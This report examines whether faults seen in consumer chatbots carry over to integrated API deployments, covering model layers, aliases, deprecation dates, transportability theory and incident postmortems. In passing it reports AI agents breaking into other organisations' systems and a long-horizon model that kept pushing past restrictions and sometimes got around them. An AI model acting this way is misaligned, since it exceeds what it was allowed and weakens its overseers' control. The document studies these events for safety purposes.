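# Do faults found in consumer chatbots predict faults in integrated AI systems?

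## What runs behind a chatbot and behind an integrated system, and how often it changes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and offer them in two main forms. A consumer chat product is a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser or on a phone, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. In an integrated deployment, an organisation builds the model into its own software, where the output can trigger actions such as holding a payment or changing a patient's record. That software usually calls the model directly through an API (a programming interface), without going through a chat product.

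Consumer chatbots and integrated systems often use models with the same name, but the name alone doesn't show whether they share a defect (any recurring unwanted behaviour, whatever part of the system causes it). Suppose a chatbot starts giving wrong drug doses, and a hospital runs software on a model of the same name. The defect can come from the network itself, from instructions that only the chatbot has, from a filter, or from a bug in the code that serves the model. The hospital may run only some of those parts, and it may run last year's version of them.

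### From the base model up to the user

A developer first trains a network on large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, to produce a base model. Chat products and integrated deployments of the same generation probably share a base model in most cases, though outsiders often have to infer this. Sometimes the provider states it, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and described them as the same underlying model. In other cases, outsiders have only the version numbers to go by. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the API release of GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and of GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, but neither entry specifies whether the second model has a new base or just more training on the old one.

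That later training is post-training, which shapes the base model's behaviour through fine-tuning on examples and through reinforcement learning. Chatbots and integrated systems can start to differ at this stage. For about a year OpenAI sold its GPT-5 generations as general, chat and coding models, which shared a base but had different post-training. A change to one did not necessarily reach the others. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, the quick-answering model in ChatGPT, in October 2025 with training to recognise signs of distress, and announced the rollout for ChatGPT users. In February 2026 it changed the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API. A hospital using the original general version of GPT-5 would have received neither change.

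Organisations can also add their own post-training by fine-tuning a provider's already post-trained model on their own examples. OpenAI is phasing this option out. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, cut off those that hadn't used it recently on 2 July, and will refuse all new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the models they were built on. A bank that fine-tuned a model on its complaint letters, for example, will lose it at that point. If the bank stays with OpenAI, it will then probably move to a standard model, with the same quirks that other customers get.

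A snapshot is one fixed, dated set of model weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new snapshot without the customer changing anything. Aliases can be harmless if the old snapshots stay available. In January 2026, OpenAI pointed the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a December 2025 snapshot, but customers could still request the October one by its dated name.

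OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes an alias, chat-latest, that gives API customers the model then in use in ChatGPT. Between 5 May and 7 October 2026, OpenAI pointed it to five different snapshots. OpenAI also changed its description of the alias, from the latest Instant model in ChatGPT in May, to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers in August, to the latest for Business and Enterprise users as well in October. Each time, OpenAI recommended a model other than chat-latest for production use. The programmer Simon Willison had already called an older alias of this kind, chatgpt-4o-latest, risky to build software against because it tended to change without warning (Willison, 2025). An integrated deployment that follows the provider's advice will therefore usually not run the snapshot that the public is using, even if the two share most of their training.

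A chatbot and an integrated system almost never share a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The hospital writes its own, and ChatGPT's contains OpenAI's choices about personality. In January 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, which would not have affected an API customer using its own prompt.

Settings can also change, sometimes by accident. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and a setting controls how long they may take. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and unintentionally shortened a third, called Extended, which it restored on 4 February. For 25 days, people who had asked for extended thinking got less of it, while a bank calling the same model through the API with its own setting was presumably unaffected.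 But API defaults can change between models too. The default reasoning effort was medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1 and medium again for GPT-5.5, as OpenAI noted at each release. A customer that had never set the value itself would have got a different amount of reasoning with each migration.

Routers and filters sit between the user and the model. A router picks which model answers, and a filter blocks or diverts requests. The model named on the screen in ChatGPT is therefore not always the one that replied. During 2025, OpenAI's router sent parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, and from October it sent many of them to the updated GPT-5 Instant instead. In March 2026, OpenAI made the small GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A direct API call to a named model would normally bypass both the distress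 routing and the fallback.

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of filters making one model behave like several. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect each request. When they flag a request that concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a rival), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which went to vetted partners, is the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a third version for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology filter but keep the cybersecurity filter.

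The same flag can also have different consequences in different products. According to Aesop Academy (2026), a secondary source, the API returns a refusal when a request to Fable 5 is blocked, unless the developer has switched on the option for another Claude model to take over. If that's right, a flagged request that gets a slightly weaker answer in the chat app could get no answer in a hospital's software if that option is off.

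Filters can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in mid-June 2026, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model came back on 1 July behind a new classifier. The classifier blocks one reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If a software firm's debugging tool began to stall in July, the firm was still calling the same model name as in June, and it could not have learned from a snapshot date what had changed.

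Integrated deployments usually wrap the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. Chatbots can have tools too, and by mid-2025 ChatGPT could already search the web, analyse files and run Python code. The two differ in which tools the model has and what those tools can affect. ChatGPT's web search can fetch a misleading page, but a bank's deployment might include a tool that releases money.

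Most organisations write at least part of the scaffold themselves, so this layer has been one of the least shared. That may be changing. In September 2026 OpenAI opened a beta of its Agents API, in which OpenAI runs the loop with the same software it uses in Codex, its coding product. At the end of October it made the loop compact long histories in the background by default. For customers who kept the default, the scaffold's behaviour changed while their model and prompts stayed the same. OpenAI has also shut down older scaffolding, including the Assistants API in August 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring of agents' work through the API, which can stop a conversation for review.

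The lowest layer is the machines and code that run the weights. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers in February 2026 and said the weights had not changed. But faults in this layer can still degrade a model's performance. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers the model can process. The bug had degraded the models' understanding of images, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. It had fixed a similar but smaller fault in GPT-5.4 eight days after that model's release. A hospital that tested an X-ray tool built on one of these models between its release and the fix would have measured the effects of the bug along with the model's ability. The September fix improved results in the API and in Codex. OpenAI did not mention ChatGPT,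 so it is unclear whether the fault affected the chatbot's users.

Chatbots and integrated systems differ most in their users and tasks. The figure of under 5% of sessions for Fable 5 is an average over everyone who used it. Anthropic chose at launch to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a hospital's research group would have received answers from the weaker model far more often than someone planning a holiday. Even where every technical layer matches, a rate measured among the general public is a poor estimate of the rate on a hospital ward.

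### Who gets a new model first

The strongest models of 2026 often reached institutions before the public, but the idea that public use gives institutions early warning depends on the public getting new models first. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under Project Glasswing. The public got a model of that class only in June, with Fable 5. Any defect specific to the new class could therefore have shown up in security work about two months before chatbot users could report it.

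The public then had access for three days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which obliged Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By 30 June some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 with the government's approval, and general users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the partners can test both before broad release. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the next version of Fable, 5.1, went on general release on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity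 and life sciences.

OpenAI also restricts some models, but at least some of them are built differently. It described GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it offered to approved security teams from August 2026, as purpose-trained. In the autumn it added GPT-6 Cyber and a biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind, which is open only to approved organisations. The design affects whether a lesson from one deployment also holds in another. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ in their filters, so a habit of the model itself should appear in both. Anthropic relied on this when it ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar. A purpose-trained model can have defects from its extra training that ChatGPT's users may never encounter.

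Much less is public about the models that governments run under their own contracts. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the company's current and retired models, includes the Mythos line but no model labeled as a government or hospital edition. The independent tracker endoflife.date omits OpenAI's restricted Daybreak security models from its table. Outsiders will often have no document that shows whether a ministry's system uses the same model snapshot as ChatGPT.

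### How long a version lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index and tracks which model leads it. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus replaced it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 leaders up to June 2026. The 17 held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days. Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, and notes that several stays would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

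The seven-week figure measures how long a model leads the index, not how long it stays in service. GPT-5 led for 61 days, but its snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 shuts down in the API on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, about eight times as long. A bank does not need to switch models because a rival scores two points higher. Version churn, the frequent replacement of models, prompts and settings in running products, is still fast, but the seven-week figure does not measure it.

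The notice that providers give and the dates they actually switch models off are better evidence of how long models stay in service. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants such as chat and coding models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

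Release dates from endoflife.date and shutdown dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* show how long models stay available. GPT-5.3 Chat lasted a little over five months, from 3 March to 10 August 2026, while the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 chat models and the coding variants of GPT-5.1 lasted about eight months each. General models last longer, but their lives may be getting shorter. The first GPT-4 snapshot ran for three years, the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will have run for almost 26 months, and GPT-5 gets 16 months. Three models are too few to establish a trend, particularly since GPT-5.2 is still running with no shutdown date. Anthropic's recent models fall in a similar range. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months. For nearly all its current models, Anthropic gives a date, about one year after release, before which it doesn't expect to retire them.

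The stated notice periods are also not fully reliable. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models would leave the API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, but these appear to be general models, for which the stated minimum is six months. A poster in the OpenAI Developer Community complained about a shutdown "without required notice".

This is a problem for a hospital that has spent months checking a model against its own cases and wants it to stay the same. Calling a dated snapshot fixes the weights only until the shutdown date. OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity that keeps a model available to one customer after that date. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules, which can give customers more or less time, so the same Claude model can have different end dates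 in two hospitals. OpenAI's arrangements for health-care customers don't obviously solve the problem. The compliance process it introduced in October 2026 lets eligible organisations accept a standard agreement under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, but OpenAI did not mention a frozen clinical version in the announcement.

Running the model in-house is the only way to freeze the whole system. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customise models on their own infrastructure. An organisation that keeps the files can use the same version for as long as it likes, but these models are older and weaker than the ones OpenAI hosts. Organisations that use hosted models can freeze one layer at most. A hospital that calls a hosted snapshot by its dated name has fixed the weights, but the provider can still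 retune the classifiers or repair an image encoder around them, as happened with Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol.

### When one side keeps a model that the other has lost

Providers retire models from the chat product and from the API on separate schedules, so public observation can end well before integrated use does. For example, OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but made no change to the API at the time. It let companies with ChatGPT business accounts keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. After that, the model was available only through the API, for another nine months. The table compares the dates OpenAI announced for retiring models from ChatGPT with its final dates for shutting them down in the API.

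| Model | Leaves ChatGPT | Leaves the API | Which lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 14 July 2025 | ChatGPT, by 11 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 | API, by 11 months |
| o4-mini | 13 February 2026 | 23 October 2026 | API, by 8 months |
| GPT-5 | 13 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 | API, by 10 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | API, by nearly 13 months |
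| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 | API, by 3½ months |

GPT-4.5, by contrast, left the API before it left ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered it in the API only as a preview and withdrew it after four and a half months, while paying ChatGPT users kept it for almost another year. Complaints about GPT-4.5 in early 2026 would not have been about a model that any OpenAI API customer was then using, though they might still have been informative about related models.

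Even the 11 months for GPT-4o make the earlier overlap look greater than it was. ChatGPT ran a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept updating, not one of the dated snapshots that businesses could pin. API customers could reach that version through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI scheduled to close on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The snapshots still in the API at the end were from August and November 2024, before the updates that ChatGPT users saw in 2025. So for more than a year, the public had been seeing a different, though closely related, version of the bank's GPT-4o under the same name.

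There are some signs that chatbots and integrated systems now share more of their models and training. In August 2026 OpenAI was recommending one model, gpt-5.6-sol, as the replacement for its old chat models, most of its old coding models and the full-size general ones. It had also described GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, as the first model to combine the training of its coding line with that of GPT-5, and a month later it built those coding abilities into the general GPT-5.4. If customers follow this recommendation, faults in gpt-5.6-sol will turn up in both customer-service bots and coding tools.

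However, a recommendation is weak evidence of what anyone runs, and this one changed. By mid-November OpenAI was recommending gpt-6.1-sol to users of GPT-5, gpt-6-sol to users of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and the much cheaper gpt-6-luna to users of the last GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Two departments of one bank could now both follow the advice and end up on different models if they started on different ones.

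The separate chat model has not quite disappeared either. OpenAI released numbered chat variants of its general models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3. The table at endoflife.date lists none for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, but the rolling chat-latest alias remains. In its last announced update to that alias, on 7 October 2026, OpenAI still advised API customers to use the GPT-6 family in production and chat-latest to try the newest improvements for chat. This suggests that ChatGPT's main model was still different from the models OpenAI recommended to businesses.

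## When a fault in one product is evidence about another

OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models to the public helps make later models safer. Under this policy, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches what goes wrong, and applies the lessons to the next one. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and they try things that a test team would not think of. If a hospital's software runs on a related model, the hospital could learn of a fault from public use before it affects a patient.

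In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI bases its policy on the view that AI will develop through a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which gives practice for the next. If AI instead advanced in one sudden jump, developers could learn little about the systems after the jump from the ones before it, and the only way to prepare would be to treat today's models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI took that approach when it initially held back its early model GPT-2, but it now expects the more gradual path.

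OpenAI's chief executive has since restated the policy more than once. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called it one of the most important things the company had figured out, though not its only safety strategy. In November 2026 he went further, saying that the only known way to make the technology safe is to face reality, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). By then OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Altman described those incidents as lessons too.

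The argument depends on successive models being similar enough for lessons from one to apply to the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a phase change between models can make earlier precautions stop working. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

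But OpenAI is mostly talking about lessons that apply from one model to its successor. A hospital that watches ChatGPT for warnings needs lessons that apply from one product to another, which may be running at the same time with different instructions, tools and users. This difference between the systems is the main objection to the early-warning argument.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses this objection as a formula, B = f(M, S, C). B is a deployed system's behaviour, M is the model's weights, S is everything built around them (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools), and C is the context, including the users, the task and the human oversight. In the paper's example, two clinical systems use identical weights, so testing the weights could not tell them apart. One passes a question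 about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other has the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies and gives no recommendation until it has them.

One experiment tested three frontier models in four setups, ranging from a plain chatbot to explicit instructions to help the user check the answer. Raters scored 180 transcripts without knowing which setup had produced each one. The checking instructions raised one model to the top of the scale for helping users verify its answers, but had no measurable effect on another. An organisation therefore can't correct the chatbot's results by assuming that its own prompt will shift every model's behaviour by the same amount.

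Calling the model directly doesn't avoid the problem either. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) points out that a direct API call is itself a context, and that a model's safe behaviour may be fitted to it.

This shows that M alone does not determine B, but M can still be evidence about B. If two systems share their weights, and the prompt and tools have little influence on a particular fault, finding it in one system is good evidence that the other has it. An organisation needs to know which differences between the systems affect which faults.

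### When a finding can move between settings

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with causes and effects, has a theory of when this works. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call it transportability. Suppose researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in every age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If each age group responds in the same way in both cities, they can reweight the results:

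P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z), summed over all ages z

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and the star marks New York. do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment instead of just observing who takes it. The formula weights the trial's effect at each age by the share of New Yorkers of that age.

The same correction works for fault rates. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of questions about drug doses wrong in a particular way, and 0.01% of all other questions. Dose questions make up 1% of the chatbot's conversations but 60% of those in a hospital system that uses the same model. The overall fault rate is then about 0.03% in the chatbot and 1.2% in the hospital system, 40 times as high, although the model's fault rate for each kind of question is the same in both.

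To use the formula, the hospital has to know its own mix of questions, and it often can. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a bounded workflow may allow a defensible statistical model of future inputs, while open-ended conversation with a chatbot is much harder to model.

The harder condition is that each kind of question must have the same fault rate in both products. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail by changing their example. Suppose the trial recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency has no effect on the treatment but tends to rise or fall with age. Suppose also that proficiency scores in New York differ from those in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles result applies without correction if New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and simply acquire language skills earlier, but not if New Yorkers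 are older. Both explanations could produce the same scores, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

The label "questions about drug doses" could be misleading in this way, because it covers both a parent asking how much paracetamol to give a child and a pharmacist adjusting an antibiotic for kidney failure. If the fault mostly affects questions like the pharmacist's, reweighting by the label will underestimate the hospital's fault rate.

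To track such differences, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and add a marker, called a selection variable, to each part that may work differently in the two settings. Leaving a part unmarked means claiming that it works the same way in both. A finding is transportable if the answer for the new setting follows uniquely from the diagram, the original data and experiment, and observations in the new setting. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) states that a finding is transportable if it can be rewritten, using a fixed set of algebraic rules, so that the markers appear only in terms that can be estimated by observation alone. For causal effects, if no such rewriting exists, the finding is not transportable without further assumptions. In plain terms, a finding can move if the parts that differ don't affect the outcome, or if someone can measure those parts and adjust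 for them.

For a chatbot and a hospital system, the markers of difference would go on the system prompt, the filters, the tools and the users, and often on the post-training. The base model might have none. In that case, a fault that comes from the base model and is barely affected by prompts could carry over. If the chatbot's system prompt causes the fault, the cause has a marker, and the chatbot's fault rate is no guide to the hospital system's. In the extreme case, where every part has a marker, findings from one setting can't be applied to the other, and the hospital has to measure everything afresh.

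Pearl and Bareinboim also suggest why researchers list threats to generalisation more often than they state the assumptions that would permit it. Listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. The "different system" objection is one such threat. It is correct, but a hospital that wants to use public reports needs the assumption that the fault comes from a particular layer and that the hospital runs the same layer.

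Outsiders often can't tell whether that is true. The hospital may, for example, run a weaker version of the model that someone else tested. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared 128 medical answers from different classes of model in one language pair. A frontier model gave advice in Hausa consistent with national guidelines. The problem was the class of model that clinics with few resources can run. Such a model may also be quantised, meaning that its weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. The study calls a safety claim based on the wrong tier "not false so much as inapplicable". It covers only three conditions and a single frontier model, but the same concern applies to any organisation that picks a provider's cheap model because the flagship did well in public.

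Differences that ought to be irrelevant can also matter. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) had models play seven economic games, such as choosing between lotteries or splitting money with someone. They wrote 40 versions of each game with the same payoffs but a different story. They fitted a simple equation to a model's choices in some versions, applied it to a version left out of the fitting, and compared it with an equation fitted directly to that version.

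The gap ranges from 0, where the two equations do equally well by any standard, to 1. Across four models it averaged 0.349. The average was 0.052 for lotteries but 0.525 for the trust game and the dictator game, where the model decides how much to give another player. These figures are the most that any score between 0 and 1 could change, and a particular score may change much less.

The four models were also small or old by current standards. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average gap from 0.373 to 0.326, although it widened the gap in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came close to the best result in each of the three games it played. But the differences between games are large, and they suggest that a fault in how a model handles numbers may carry over more reliably than a fault in how it treats people.

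### Estimating whether a fault carries over

An organisation that hears about a fault in a chatbot usually won't know which layer caused it, but it can still reason with probabilities. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no study has measured them.

A fault in a consumer chatbot may lie in the weights that the chatbot shares with a bank's system, in post-training that only the chat variant received, in the chatbot's prompt and settings, or in its product code. For each source, the table gives a starting probability, the chance that such a fault also appears in the bank's system, and the chance that it reproduces when somebody sends the same request through the API to a different snapshot.

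| Where the fault lies | Starting probability | Appears in the bank's system | Reproduces through the API | Probability if it reproduces | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Chat-only post-training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Prompt and settings | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Product code | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

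Even a fault in the shared weights has only a 60% chance of appearing at the bank, because the bank's prompt might suppress it or its staff might never make a request that triggers it. A fault from chat-only post-training still has a 10% chance, because the provider may have used similar examples to train its other variants.

Before any test, the chance that the bank has the fault is

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.218

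or about 22%. So the report deserves some attention, but the bank is probably unaffected.

Now someone runs the API test, which may take one person an afternoon. The overall chance that the fault reproduces is 37%. If it does, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the cause is in the shared weights rises from 30% to 73%. The chance that the bank has the fault rises to about 47%, and the bank should look for it immediately. If the fault doesn't reproduce, the chance that the bank has it falls to about 7%, and looking for it can probably wait.

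The calculation treats the API result and the bank's system as independent once the fault's layer is known. But a fault that is easy to trigger will tend to show up in both, so the test should be more informative than the calculation suggests. In the extreme case, where every fault that reaches the bank also reproduces in the API test, a positive result would mean a 59% chance that the bank's system has the fault, and a negative result would rule it out.

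The first estimate also depends on the starting probabilities. It would be 11% if the chance of a shared-weights fault were 10% instead of 30%, and 38% if that chance were 60%, with the other probabilities rescaled to match. Anyone who wants to use public reports this way therefore needs a record of where past faults originated.

### Whether the warning comes in time

The example starts with a fault that somebody has already noticed. Version churn reduces the chance of that, because users may have only a few months with a version before the provider replaces it. The chance of at least one recognised report during that time is

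1 − exp(−p · n · d · T)

where p is the fault rate per conversation, n is the number of conversations a day, d is the share of occurrences that someone recognises as a fault, and T is the number of days in service. Multiplying the four gives the expected number of recognised reports. The exponential term is the chance of getting none, assuming that occurrences are independent and the rate stays constant.

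As another illustration, suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations in a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, so it happens ten times a day. If users recognise one occurrence in a thousand, they report it once every 100 days on average. The chance of at least one report is 39% over 50 days and 99% over 500 days. After 50 days, the fault would have occurred about 500 times, probably without a single report. GPT-5.3 Chat was available in the API for 160 days, over which the chance of at least one report would be 80%.

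An integrated system with a thousandth of the traffic can reveal a fault just as quickly if its results are checked. With 100,000 uses a day and the same fault rate, the fault would occur once every 100 days on average. If the checks detect every occurrence, the chance of finding the fault within 50 days is also 39%. That is optimistic, but a bank that reconciles each payment against its ledger might come close for some faults. Someone who asks a chatbot about a dose and gets a plausible wrong answer, however, may never find out. A large public audience therefore helps most with faults that are obvious to users.

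A fault can persist when a model is replaced, which gives users longer to find it. If the fault lies in a base model shared by ten successive 50-day versions, and occurs at the same rate in each, users have had 500 days to find it, compared with 50 if it arose in the post-training of one version. Frequent replacement is therefore most likely to hide faults peculiar to one version. Those faults matter less to organisations running something else, but they still matter to an organisation that has pinned that version.

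### Faults that chat users have not reported

A long period without reports can be good evidence that a model doesn't have a fault, but only if the fault could appear in the chatbot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the one-in-10-million fault. If chat users report nothing for 50 days, the chance falls to about 6%, and after 500 days it is below 0.1%.

Now suppose the fault is a tendency to release a payment twice when the first attempt times out. A chatbot that can't release payments will never show this fault, even if the model has the tendency, so the chance stays at 10% however much people use the chatbot. A fault seen in chat may have a cause that also affects the bank's system, but the absence of a fault in chat is almost no evidence about actions that chat never allows. Later experiments with tools measure how much behaviour changes once such actions are possible.

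Faults found in chat may still hint at faults in the bank's system. If chat users report that the model often loses track of what it has already done, the bank has reason to worry that its system might repeat payments. But the bank would have to make that connection itself, and a lack of such complaints would be only weak reassurance.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow. On almost every trip, a customer in a snowy region drives in conditions that the tests barely covered. If a rare condition has probability ε of appearing in each of m independent tests, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which for small ε is nearly the same as the formula for churn. A 95% chance requires about 3/ε tests.

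Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately any method can estimate the risk in use from too few tests. Suppose the expected number of times the condition comes up in the whole test set is at most one sixth. Then any method will, for some models, be wrong on average by at least 5/24 of δL, where δ is how often the condition arises in real use and L is how much worse the model does when it arises. If half of all real requests trigger a total failure, that average error is at least ten percentage points. This is a worst-case result about models that behave identically to safe ones until the condition arises. Ordinary faults may show some sign before then.

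Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, criticised the company's March 2025 statement because he thought it favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard is particularly weak for integrated systems if the evidence comes from chat, where some of the dangerous actions those systems can take are impossible.

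OpenAI had a related problem with a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's existing tests missed some of the unwanted behaviour that appeared when its staff began using the model. When the model hit a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, whereas earlier models had generally stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which would be hard to notice in a short chat.

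OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It counts this as a success for iterative deployment, which seems fair, but the incidents happened while a small, closely monitored group was using the model for long autonomous tasks. That use is much closer to an integrated deployment than to a public chatbot.

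## Incident reports: where the fault lay and which products it reached

After a visible failure, a provider sometimes publishes a postmortem, an account of what broke, when and why. It may also identify the layer where the fault began and list the products affected. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 have accounts detailed enough to compare. They involve ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

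### Goblins in ChatGPT and Codex

From November 2025, ChatGPT users saw a growing number of metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly after it launched GPT-5.1, though it may have begun earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include the word in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

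OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and a second analysis showed that most of it came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI found that Nerdy's system prompt, which told the model to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world, explained only part of the habit. If the prompt had been the whole cause, the habit would have stayed in ChatGPT, because no bank would use that prompt. But OpenAI had also rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for answering in a Nerdy style, and the reward favoured answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI discovered this by using Codex to compare training outputs that contained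 "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also grew without the prompt. Over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions. If they tripled with the prompt, for example, they roughly tripled without it, though presumably from a much lower starting point. OpenAI explains the spread as a feedback loop:

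1. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, such as a goblin metaphor.
3. The model then produces the tic more often in its rollouts, the answers it generates during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of these rollouts as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the tic even more readily, which puts more of it into later rollouts.

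The reuse of rollouts matters most for other products. A reward affects only the training run that uses it, but a company can put a saved answer that mentions goblins into the training data of a later model or a different variant. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

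The evidence that the reward favoured creatures is strong, but the evidence for the rest of the loop is more circumstantial, because OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the reward or without the reused answers. A later section covers controlled experiments on how traits pass between related models.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI's employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress it. Businesses that call GPT-5.5 through the API presumably got the habit without the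 instruction, but OpenAI gave no figures for the API.

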